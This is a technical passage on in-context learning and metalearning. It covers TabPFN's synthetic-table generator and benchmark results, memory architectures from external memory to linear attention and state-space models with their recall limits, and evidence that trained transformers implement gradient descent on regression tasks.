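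Each training episode had its own grammar, with four words for single symbols and three random functions. Each function had a name, took one or two arguments, and repeated and rearranged them according to a random rule. In each episode, a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights was given 14 solved examples and had to answer up to 10 new instructions. It also had to reproduce the solved examples, much like the extra loss in Lake's earlier study. Training used 100,000 episodes, and none of their grammars matched the test grammar, even when words and colours were swapped.

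Twenty-five people learned the test language from the same 14 examples and answered 80.7% of the new instructions correctly. The transformer scored 82.4% when Lake and Baroni sampled answers from its output probabilities, and 100% when they took its most probable answers. Both transformer scores come from the most systematic of ten training runs.

The network's overall error rate was close to people's largely by design. Lake and Baroni had replaced some correct training answers with typical human mistakes, such as translating every word into exactly one circle, at about the rate that people made them. The perfect score is better evidence that the network had learned to work out a new grammar from examples.

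Lake and Baroni also trained networks on SCAN and on COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas. They swapped word meanings between episodes. On the SCAN test with "jump", their network's error rate was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. On COGS tests of new words and word combinations, the rates were 0.87% and 6.08%. But their networks got every answer wrong on SCAN instructions that required longer outputs than in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Swapping word meanings gives practice only with new vocabulary, not new structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that a network can handle unfamiliar items within an episode if the episode as a whole resembles those in training.

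### Generating tables from random causal models

The most developed use of generated tasks is predicting one column of a table, called the target, from the other columns, called features. A table might have one patient per row and one measurement per column. For about twenty years the best methods were mostly gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. These methods, which include the widely used XGBoost and CatBoost, normally train a new model from scratch for each table.

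A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, trains on synthetic tables instead and learns a new table from context. The best-known one is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, presented in a version for tables of up to 10,000 rows. Each of its training tables comes from a random structural causal model, a network of variables in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise. The generator works as follows:

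1. Choose the number of rows, the number of features and the difficulty at random.
2. Draw a random graph with arrows from causes to effects and no cycles. Some graphs have disconnected parts, which produce features with no bearing on the target.
3. Give each arrow a random function, such as a tiny neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories.
4. For each row, put random noise into the variables that have no causes and calculate all the others from them, adding more noise along each arrow.
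5. Choose some variables at random as features and one as the target. The rest stay hidden.
6. Distort some features, round others into a few levels and delete some values, to imitate untidy real data.

Suppose variable A influences B and C. If the generator picks B and C as features and A as the target, the network has to infer a cause from its effects. Another draw from the same graph might use A as the feature and C as the target, with B hidden.

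The generator then hides the targets of some rows, and the network predicts them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{test}} \mid X_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}})\big],$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ contains the rows with visible targets, $X_{\text{test}}$ and $y_{\text{test}}$ are the features and targets of the other rows, and $\theta$ now stands for the network's weights. This is the log loss again, so the ideal is Bayesian prediction with the generator as the prior. Training covered about 130 million synthetic tables and took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

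### How TabPFN reads a real table

A user gives TabPFN all the rows with known targets as context, along with the rows to predict. TabPFN is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for every cell. In each layer, a cell first gathers information from the other cells in its row, then from the same column in other rows. The rows to predict can use information from the rows with known targets but not from each other, so adding another row to predict doesn't change the predictions for the rest. Unlike in the image episodes, the order of the rows with known targets doesn't affect the predictions either.

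TabPFN outputs a probability for each class or, for a numerical target, a distribution over several thousand narrow intervals. A single pass through the network therefore replaces both fitting a model and predicting with it. But the default version runs four passes for classification and eight for numerical targets, each on a differently prepared copy of the table, and averages the results. TabPFN can also store the activations for the solved rows and reuse them for new queries.

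### The 2025 results

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on real tables from public benchmarks, 29 for classification and 28 for regression (predicting a number). The tables had at most 10,000 rows, 500 features and 10 classes. They split each table at random ten times, using 90% of the rows as context and 10% for testing. They compared TabPFN with XGBoost, CatBoost, LightGBM, random forests, linear models, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks, allowing each of these methods up to four hours for tuning its settings.

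They rescaled the scores so that the best method on a table got 1 and the worst got 0. CatBoost was the strongest competitor with default settings:

| Task and measure | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (ROC AUC) | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression (root mean squared error) | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.875 |

ROC AUC measures how well a method ranks members of a class above non-members. Because of the rescaling, two methods that differ by a fraction of a percentage point can get 1 and 0. The table therefore shows how consistently TabPFN came near the top rather than how much more accurate it was. CatBoost won on some individual datasets.

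Default TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average for classification, and beat all these methods even after they had been tuned for four hours. It also beat AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, on classification, but beating AutoGluon on regression took tuning and a combination of several TabPFN models. TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the others on ordinary processors, but a graphics card didn't help the others on tables this small.

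TabPFN is slower than CatBoost, however, at making a single new prediction. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns of context, TabPFN needed 0.2 seconds and CatBoost needed 0.0002. Hollmann and colleagues expected tree-based methods to do better on larger tables and on targets that change very abruptly.

### Newer versions and rivals

Prior Labs, a company where several of the Nature paper's authors work, has since raised the size limits considerably:

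| Version | Released | Rows | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (the Nature version) | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 at full length, 2,000 up to 100,000 rows | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

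The network in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) can handle a million rows because it first compresses each row into one list of numbers, then learns from those lists rather than from individual cells.

Several rivals now use the same approach, including TabICLv2, EXAONE-Tabular and Google's TabFM, which was announced in June (Kong and Das, 2026, *Introducing TabFM*). According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the 3.5 family ranks first on all seven benchmarks the company tried. On TabArena, a set of 51 tables with up to 100,000 rows, its top variant, Thinking, won 57% of comparisons with the best version of TabFM and 96% with the best conventional method. Thinking does extra computation for each table, using a method that Prior Labs keeps secret. The openly available TabPFN-3.5 also beats TabFM on TabArena, in about a tenth of the time.

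Not all the benchmarks are independent of the company, since several of TabArena's creators also co-wrote the TabPFN-3 report. None of the three creators of ScoringBench, which grades whole predicted distributions, co-wrote that report, and TabPFN-3.5 also ranks first of 52 methods there. Outside researchers have started to use the newest versions too. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (November 2026) reports that TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 needed a fraction of the time that tuning and fitting XGBoost took.

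### What the choice of tasks builds in

Changes to TabPFN's generator show how directly the training tasks shape what the model does well. TabPFN-2.5 did badly on targets that oscillate rapidly, so Prior Labs improved the generator's wave-like functions, and TabPFN-3 handled such targets well. The same update added tables with spatial structure, tables with rows ordered in time, and tasks where the query rows differ systematically from the context. For version 3.5, the company added more realistic tables with thousands of features or with categorical columns that have very many distinct values. Prior Labs also changed the architecture in both versions, so the overall gains can't all be credited to the generator.

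The 2025 generator deleted values completely at random, so an ideal predictor for its tables treats a gap as uninformative. In a hospital table, however, a missing blood test may mean that the doctor saw no reason to order one, which is evidence about the patient's health. This mismatch may matter little in practice, since Hollmann and colleagues found that TabPFN's relative performance was much the same on tables with and without missing values.

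Real data also influences a generator indirectly. Hollmann and colleagues chose their generator's settings by training many trial networks and comparing them on real development tables, separate from the test tables. Prior Labs later released Real-TabPFN-2.5, which was trained on synthetic tables and then on real ones. TabPFN-3, trained only on synthetic tables, later outperformed a tuned combination of Real-TabPFN-2.5 models on TabArena. So real training tables aren't necessary for good results, at least once the generator and the architecture are good enough.

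A mismatch is most visible when the solved rows and the query rows come from different populations. Most benchmarks split a table at random, which makes the two alike. BeyondArena also includes grouped tables, where the query rows come from a hospital or country missing from the context, and tables where they come from later dates. Prior Labs acknowledges that earlier models of this kind fell behind well-tuned conventional methods on both kinds of split, and on very large tables. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on BeyondArena overall, but tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still lead on all three of these subsets. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches them on the grouped and later-date splits, though Prior Labs evaluated some of the grouped tables slightly differently from the benchmark's own procedure.

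Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models, including TabPFN-3 and TabFM, on three datasets where the query population differed from the context. In one, the models predicted voter turnout in the American South from examples in other regions. ROC AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest losses in predicting high lead levels in children's blood across different levels of poverty. Even an ideal predictor could lose accuracy here, because some populations are harder to predict than others. Loza and colleagues ran no conventional methods for comparison, so their results don't show whether the losses came from that difficulty or from a fault in the training tasks.

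## Memory: recurrent state, external memory and attention

The training tasks determine what a network should learn during an episode, and the size of its state limits how much of that the network can keep. Some tasks need a larger state than others.

For coin flips, two counts are enough, however long the sequence. Linear regression also has a summary of fixed size. Suppose each output is $y_s = x_s^\top \theta$ plus noise, where $x_s$ is a list of $p$ inputs and $\theta$ contains $p$ unknown coefficients. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, write the ideal estimate after $t$ examples as

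$$\hat\theta_t = \Big(\sigma^2 \Sigma_\theta^{-1} + \sum_{s \le t} x_s x_s^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_{s \le t} x_s y_s,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\Sigma_\theta$ describes the prior spread of the coefficients. The two sums are a $p \times p$ matrix and a list of $p$ numbers, so a learner can add each example to them and then discard it.

Arbitrary associations have no such summary. Zhou (2026) points out in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* that if an episode pairs $n$ keys with random values from a vocabulary of $V$, a network that may have to answer for any key must store at least $n \log_2 V$ bits. The image episodes are closer to this case than to regression, because the network has to store an arbitrary label for each character along with a description good enough to recognise another drawing of it.

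### An external memory with slots

An LSTM is poorly suited to storing many separate items. In the standard design, every cell feeds into the gates of every other, so doubling the number of cells roughly quadruples the number of recurrent weights. Santoro and colleagues wanted a memory that keeps items stable, allows each to be found individually, and can grow without adding weights. They adapted the Neural Turing Machine, a network that reads from and writes to a separate table of numbers. Their version uses a 200-unit LSTM as the controller and a table $M_t$ with 128 rows, or slots, of 40 numbers each.

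To read, the controller outputs a key $k_t$ and compares it with every slot by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones:

$$K(k_t, M_t(i)) = \frac{k_t \cdot M_t(i)}{\|k_t\|\,\|M_t(i)\|}.$$

A softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, and the result $r_t$ is the weighted average of the slots:

$$w^r_t(i) = \frac{\exp K(k_t, M_t(i))}{\sum_j \exp K(k_t, M_t(j))}, \qquad r_t = \sum_i w^r_t(i)\, M_t(i).$$

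Because these weights change smoothly with the key, gradient descent can train the lookup along with the rest of the network. But the lookup is quite blurred, because a cosine never exceeds 1. Under the published formula, a perfect match gets only $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of a slot with similarity 0. The controller makes four reads per step and has to extract the relevant information from these blends of slots.

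Writing requires a decision about what to overwrite. The network keeps a usage score for each slot, which rises when it reads or writes there and otherwise decays by 1% per step:

$$w^u_t = 0.99\, w^u_{t-1} + w^r_t + w^w_t.$$

Let $w^{lu}_{t}$ be 1 for the least-used slots and 0 for the others. The write weights then mix two options,

$$w^w_t = \sigma(\alpha)\, w^r_{t-1} + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, w^{lu}_{t-1}, \qquad M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) + w^w_t(i)\, k_t,$$

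where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Near 1, the network updates the slot it has just read. Near 0, it writes to the least-used slot, which it clears first.

When a new character's label arrives, the controller can write the image and the label together to an unused slot. When another drawing of the character appears, its key should resemble the contents of that slot, so the read should retrieve the label. Santoro and colleagues describe this as a successful strategy, though they don't examine the slots to check whether the network uses it.

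Training used 100,000 episodes, and testing used new characters, five per episode. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by how many times the character had appeared.

| Learner | 2nd appearance | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with external memory | 82.8 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
| LSTM alone | 49.5 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| People | 57.3 | 81.4 | 92.4 |

The LSTM's accuracy stopped improving after the fifth appearance, well above the 20% expected from guessing but far below the other two. The human figures come from only nine people, who each did two scored episodes. Each image disappeared after they answered and they couldn't take notes, so the task tested their short-term memory as much as their ability to recognise characters.

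A harder version of the task had fifteen characters per episode and used random five-letter strings as labels. By a character's tenth appearance, the network with external memory was right 95.3% of the time, while the LSTM was right 12.7% of the time. Replacing the new writing rule with the original Neural Turing Machine's access method lowered the score to 88.4%. With a controller that had no memory of its own, the score was 43.4%, probably because the controller couldn't easily hold an image until the label came.

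Santoro and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores every example and copies the label of the most similar one. It reached only 60.0%, even with image features from a separately trained network, so unlimited storage is not enough on its own. The network with external memory did better with 128 slots, probably in part because training shaped what it stored.

Leftover contents can also slow training, as happened with five-class episodes when the memory was not cleared. Santoro and colleagues compare this to proactive interference in people, where old memories disrupt new ones. Ten-class training may have been affected less because its episodes were longer and overwrote more of the 128 slots.

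### Attention over every earlier example

A network that keeps every example needs no rule for overwriting. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* took this approach. Its prediction for a new input $\hat{x}$ is a weighted average of the known labels,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a(\hat{x}, x_i)\, y_i,$$

where $a$ is again a softmax over cosine similarities, this time between learned features of the images. The memory simply grows with the number of examples.

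On five-class Omniglot, matching networks scored 98.1% with one example per class and 98.9% with five. The paper compares these figures with the 82.8% and 94.9% of Santoro and colleagues' network, but the gap isn't all due to memory. Matching networks processed images with a convolutional network, which is designed for pictures, while the earlier network received a plain list of pixels. A baseline that compared features from an ordinary convolutional classifier by cosine similarity, with no metalearning, scored 80.0% and 95.0%.

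A matching network can only average the labels it has received. In *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017) turned this lookup into a general-purpose layer. Each attention layer in their network, SNAIL, computes its own keys, values and queries from the layer below, compares each query with all earlier keys, and outputs a weighted average of the corresponding values. Temporal convolutions between the attention layers combine information from particular earlier steps.

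Mishra and colleagues argued that a recurrent network's state is a bottleneck because information from an early example has to survive every later update. Attention gives direct access to that example. Their model, SNAIL, scored 99.07% and 99.78% on the two Omniglot tests. A stack of LSTMs with a similar number of weights, used in its place, scored 78.1% and 90.8%.

This comparison isolates the effect of memory better than the one with matching networks, because only the part that processes the sequence changed. The replacement LSTMs also did much better than the LSTM that Santoro and colleagues tested, which suggests that the earlier LSTM also lacked good image features.

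SNAIL without its convolutions did just as well on Omniglot, but did no better than random on two kinds of reward task. Mishra and colleagues suspected that attention alone can't easily combine neighbouring steps, such as an action and its result. But Kirsch and colleagues later trained a transformer that learned to link each image to its label, even though the label arrived one step later. Arda and colleagues prove, for a simplified form of attention, that one layer can't make such links however wide it is, while two layers can. The first layer pairs each input with its later label, and the second learns from the pairs.

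### State size and parameter count

Kirsch and colleagues compare how state size grows in different architectures. For a recurrent network, it is of order $N_H$, the width of the hidden layer. For a transformer, it is of order $N_K N_L N_T$, where $N_K$ is the size of the keys, $N_L$ the number of layers and $N_T$ the length of the sequence.

The standard transformer had four layers, each with eight attention heads (separate lookups that run in parallel) and keys and values of 32 numbers per head. After 100 examples, it held $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 4 \times 100 = 204{,}800$ numbers. This was 400 times as large as the state of the LSTM, which had a width of 256 and held 512 numbers across its cells and outputs. On the randomly transformed digit tasks, the LSTM labelled the hundredth image correctly 25.4% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the transformer.

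Kirsch and colleagues trained several architectures at various state sizes to separate the effect of state size from that of parameter count. Architectures with equally large states learned about equally well, even with very different parameter counts. Kirsch and colleagues also built an LSTM whose memory is a matrix instead of a vector, which gives it a large state without a matching increase in parameters.

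The evidence on ordinary LSTMs is less clear because Kirsch and colleagues found the wider ones harder to train. Some of the LSTM's poor score may come from failed optimisation rather than too small a state. Later work on linear attention provided a more controlled test by keeping the state size fixed while varying the number of weights.

### Linear attention and fast weights

The large state of a transformer is expensive. For item $t$, an attention layer with query $q_t$, keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ computes

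$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\, v_i.$$

Attention has to store every earlier key and value and compare the query with every key. The memory and the work per item both grow in proportion to $t$, so the total work grows with the square of the sequence length.

Linear attention removes the exponential and the division. What remains can be rearranged so that the keys and values combine before the query arrives:

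$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i = S_t^\top q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top.$$

A single fixed-size matrix $S_t$ replaces the whole list of examples. Unlike an LSTM, a layer that uses this matrix can still process a training sequence in parallel.

$S_t$ multiplies the query as a weight matrix would, so we can also regard it as a small network whose weights change with every item. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that linear attention is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which a "slow" network trained by gradient descent outputs keys and values that program the "fast" weights of another network. Although they are called weights, fast weights are part of the state. They change within an episode, and the outer loop trains only the slow weights.

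The drawback is that similar keys interfere with each other. Suppose we store the value 3 under the key $(1, 0)$ and then 5 under $(0.6, 0.8)$. Simple addition gives $S = (3, 0) + (3, 4) = (6, 4)$. Reading with the first key returns 6 instead of 3, and reading with the second returns 6.8 instead of 5. Only perpendicular keys avoid this, and a space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ of them.

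Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced addition with the delta rule, which first checks what the memory already returns for the new key and then stores only the correction:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t\, (v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top.$$

In the example, the memory returns 1.8 for the second key before the write, so the correction is 3.2. With $\beta_t = 1$, the new memory is $(3, 0) + 3.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.92, 2.56)$. The second key now returns exactly 5. The first returns 4.92, which is still wrong but closer to 3 than it would be with addition. The slow network sets the learning rate $\beta_t$ for each item. If a stored key arrives with a new value, the delta rule can replace the old value, whereas addition would leave the sum of both.

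Another remedy is a forget gate, which shrinks the old memory before each write, $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$, by a factor $\alpha_t$ that depends on the input. Irie and Gershman show that many recent designs, including Gated Linear Attention (GLA), RetNet and Gated DeltaNet, are fast-weight networks that differ in their update rules. The state-space model Mamba-2 is also a fast-weight network. State-space models come from a different tradition, but they too carry a fixed-size state forward through a mostly linear update. Mamba-2 adds a short convolution over recent items. Some newer layers, such as Titans and TTT, use a small neural network as the memory.

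*Test-time regression* (2025) treats all these memories as regressions that are fitted to predict values from keys as the sequence arrives. The designs differ in how much weight they give each example, what kind of function they fit and how they fit it. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) explains that linear attention and the delta rule both fit a linear function, while softmax attention fits a flexible curve by averaging nearby examples. Softmax attention has to store every example to do this, so its memory keeps growing.

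| Type of memory | Numbers stored after $t$ items | Work to update and read it |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, $n$ cells | $2n$ | grows with $n^2$ |
| External memory, $m$ slots of $c$ numbers | $mc$ | grows with $mc$ |
| Softmax attention, total width $d$ | $2td$ per layer | grows with $td$ |
| Linear attention or delta rule, $h$ heads of size $c$ | $hc^2$ per layer | grows with $hc^2$ |

### How much a fixed state can recall

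Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much less the fixed-size designs can recall than softmax attention. In their main test, the network receives random key–value pairs, new in every sequence, and must later return the correct value for many of the keys. Softmax attention solved every setting in their comparison. With a state of 1,024 numbers, the linear-attention designs retrieved at most about 32 pairs.

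With states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, simple linear attention and the delta rule both recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. Lindqvist and Orvieto then held the state size fixed and varied the total number of weights from 0.27 million to 4.4 million. The ratio stayed about the same in most configurations, except for some narrow networks and lopsided layouts. This controlled experiment supports the finding by Kirsch and colleagues, at least for pure recall.

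The ratio is far from any theoretical limit. Each value was one of 4,096 possibilities and so carried 12 bits, which means that less than 0.4 bits were recalled per number stored. Computers normally use 16 or 32 bits for each number, so better update rules could in principle store much more in the same space.

But they can't remove the limit altogether. Zhou proves that no model can combine constant computation per item, a state of constant size and recall that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The last two conflict however much computation the model uses, because it has to answer from its state and can't recover a value that the state no longer contains.

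The fixed state may still be large enough for many purposes. Lindqvist and Orvieto used the ratio to predict that one layer of their language models, whose state holds about 130,000 numbers, could recall roughly 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of that size on sequences of about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) containing 4,096 pairs. The delta rule recalled 3,442 pairs and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. A softmax layer of width 1,024 stores 2,048 numbers per token, so it holds more than 130,000 numbers after 64 tokens and about 33 million by the end of such a sequence.

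### Capacity that training leaves unused

Language models with linear attention recall much less than their state allows. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with 340 million weights on 15 billion tokens of web text. They then had the models copy a passage, supplying the correct previous tokens at every step. For passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the copy correctly and the delta-rule model 56%. At 4,096 tokens, the delta-rule model did little better than the 50% it could predict without the passage.

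After further training on copying, the same model reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens, with a state no larger than before. The state was already large enough to hold the passage, but ordinary training had not taught the model to use that capacity.

A likely reason is that ordinary text gives models little practice at looking things up in their context. Only 1.7% of the tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. On those tokens, the linear models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the softmax model's, while on all other tokens the difference was at most 0.04 nats. A model can therefore be poor at looking things up and still have a good average loss.

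To provide more practice, they repeated some sentences within the training text and gave extra weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. These changes, made for the last fifth of training, raised the linear models' accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 18.5 percentage points on average but slightly worsened their general language modelling. One linear model trained this way from the start reached 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of a softmax model with ordinary training. Softmax models also benefit from such training, so it doesn't make the two designs equal.

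### Learning a rule instead of recalling a pair

Learning from context requires generalisation as well as recall. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten architectures on a task that requires both. In each episode, a random machine with at most 12 internal states generated 10 to 20 strings from a new artificial language, and the network had to predict which symbols could come next.

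Transformers did clearly better than recurrent, state-space and convolutional networks at every amount of training data. Most of the others did worse than a simple program that counts which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the last few. The architectures differed much less on plain recall of pairs, so a good recall score doesn't guarantee good learning.

Akyürek and colleagues found evidence that the transformers were using similar counts. They then built this operation into other networks as fixed attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the last one, two or three symbols. With 2,500 training episodes, the share of valid predictions rose from 80.0% to 94.0% for RetNet and from 52.6% to 94.6% for GLA, compared with 92.6% for an unmodified transformer. These networks had mainly lacked an exact way to find matching passages. The added heads can use a search tree of short symbol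 sequences instead of storing the entire input, but the tree still grows as new sequences appear.

Arda and colleagues distinguish the strengths of the two approaches more precisely, using regression tasks in which the network also has to find the right earlier input. In one task, one of $R$ possible keys identifies that input. They prove that softmax attention needs a width of only about $\log R$ to find it, whereas a broad class of state-space models needs a state that grows almost in proportion to $R$. In experiments with 8 to 128 keys, the width a transformer needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose steeply. The transformer's advantage is in width, not total memory, because it also stores the earlier items.

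The same work proves that linear attention fails at this task at any fixed depth, which seems to contradict Lindqvist and Orvieto's finding that their layers recalled thousands of pairs. The keys probably explain the difference. Arda and colleagues used keys with only about $\log R$ dimensions, so the keys must overlap. In the recall test, every key was a separate token, and training could move the tokens' representations apart.

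State-space models do better than transformers when the input the network needs is always a fixed number of steps back. A short convolution can retrieve that input, which leaves the recurrent state free to accumulate what the network has learned. In a test where feedback arrived 16 steps late, the smallest transformer that performed well used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 model that did.

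The architectures also tend to learn different ways of weighting old examples. In single-layer tests by Arda and colleagues, transformers gave old and recent examples similar weight, while Mamba-2 gave older ones exponentially less, regardless of which suited the task. Mamba-2's excess error was 1.9 times the transformer's when equal weighting was ideal, and the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's when it was better to give recent examples more weight. Starting training from parameters that favoured the opposite pattern largely closed both gaps, so each architecture could represent either pattern but learned one more readily.

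## Learning algorithms found inside trained networks

Training determines what a network computes from the information it stores during an episode, within the limits the architecture sets on what it can store. Researchers have mostly studied this computation on linear regression, because its standard algorithms are well understood and their predictions are easy to compare with a network's.

### In-context linear regression

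In this task, each episode has its own hidden list of $d$ coefficients, $w$. The network receives random inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, sometimes with added noise, and must predict $w \cdot x_q$ for a query $x_q$.

Least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients and minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2, \qquad \text{with solution} \quad \hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

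where each row of $X$ is one input and $y$ lists the outputs. For normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and coefficients centred on zero with variance $\tau^2$, setting $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ gives the Bayes-optimal estimate, already familiar from the discussion of memory.

Suppose there is one coefficient, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. The true rule is $y = 2x$, so the correct answer is 6. Here $X^\top X = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $X^\top y = 2 + 8 = 10$. Least squares gives a coefficient of $10/5 = 2$ and predicts 6. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 gives $10/5.25 \approx 1.905$ and predicts about 5.71. The penalty pulls the estimate toward zero, which reduces error on average when outputs are noisy but adds a small error here.

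### What transformers learned to fit

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights on noiseless linear regression problems with 20 coefficients. They scaled the error so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. After 20 examples, which are just enough to determine the coefficients, least squares had no error and the transformer had an error of 0.02. After 40 examples, the transformer's error was 0.0006.

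They then trained separate transformers on three harder families of functions, all with 20 inputs:

| Family | Examples | Transformer's error | Standard method's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, only 3 non-zero coefficients | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Two-layer neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network trained with Adam) |

Lasso is a form of regression that favours coefficients of exactly zero, and Adam is a variant of gradient descent. The transformer beat XGBoost on decision trees partly because of prior knowledge. Every split in these trees depended only on whether an input was positive, which the transformer, unlike XGBoost, could learn from its training tasks. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, its error fell to 0.31.

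For the linear task, they ruled out several simple explanations. The transformer couldn't have been recalling a similar function from training, because even the best match among the 32 million it had seen would have given an error of about 0.2. It also wasn't averaging the outputs of nearby examples. It still did well when all the context inputs came from one region of space and the query almost always came from another.

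A third simple method estimates $w$ by averaging the products $y_i x_i$, and it did much worse than the transformer. Apart from the step size, this method is one step of gradient descent starting from zero.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

The squared error $L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ has the gradient $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$. At $w = 0$ this equals $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

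$$w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w_1 \cdot x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_q).$$

A linear attention layer outputs $\sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$. If each item in the sequence contains both $x_i$ and $y_i$, the layer's weights can make $x_i$ the key, $\eta y_i$ the value and $x_q$ the query. The output is then exactly the prediction after one gradient step. The layer's fast weights, the sum of keys times values, are the coefficients $w_1$.

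In the example with a step size of 0.1, the new coefficient is $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$, so the prediction is 3, half the correct answer. The first layer can also subtract its predictions from the context outputs, leaving errors of $2 - 1 = 1$ and $4 - 2 = 2$. A second layer applied to these errors adds $0.1 \times (1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2) \times 3 = 1.5$, which brings the prediction to 4.5, just as a second gradient step would. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

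Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues introduced this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), building on the earlier work on fast weights. They call networks that learn this way mesa-optimisers, a term for trained systems that themselves perform optimisation.

### Does training find this solution?

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) stresses that training may not find suitable weights even if they exist. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether it does by training a single linear attention layer on problems with ten inputs and ten noiseless examples. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step, using the step size that worked best across 10,000 tasks.

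The trained layer and the gradient step made nearly identical predictions, and these changed in nearly the same way as the query changed. After a correction for overall scale, the trained weights were approximately those constructed to perform the gradient step, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss. The layer and the gradient step also got worse together when inputs came from a wider range than in training. This is unusually direct evidence of the procedure the layer uses, because it comes from the weights as well as the outputs.

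Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, explains what such a layer needs to learn when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. For a context of $\ell$ examples, its prediction is approximately

$$x_q^\top\, \Gamma\, \Big(\frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i\Big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a matrix set by training. Since $y_i \approx w \cdot x_i$, the average in brackets is roughly $w$ multiplied by the covariance of the inputs, a matrix describing their spread. To recover $w$, $\Gamma$ should be the inverse of that covariance. This is called preconditioned gradient descent, and it amounts to using a different step size in each direction.

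In the two-point example, the average of $y_i x_i$ is 5 and the average squared input is 2.5. Setting $\Gamma = 1/2.5$ gives $3 \times 0.4 \times 5 = 6$, the exact answer. But $\Gamma$ is fixed after training, while the spread of a small set of inputs varies from episode to episode, so one layer can't be exact for every episode.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a deeper network, with five linear attention layers, outperformed five steps of plain gradient descent. It closely matched GD++, a variant that also shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that learning proceeds at a more even pace. In these deeper networks, averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved the loss. The match to gradient descent was looser in networks with softmax attention and the other standard parts of a transformer.

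### Evidence for several algorithms

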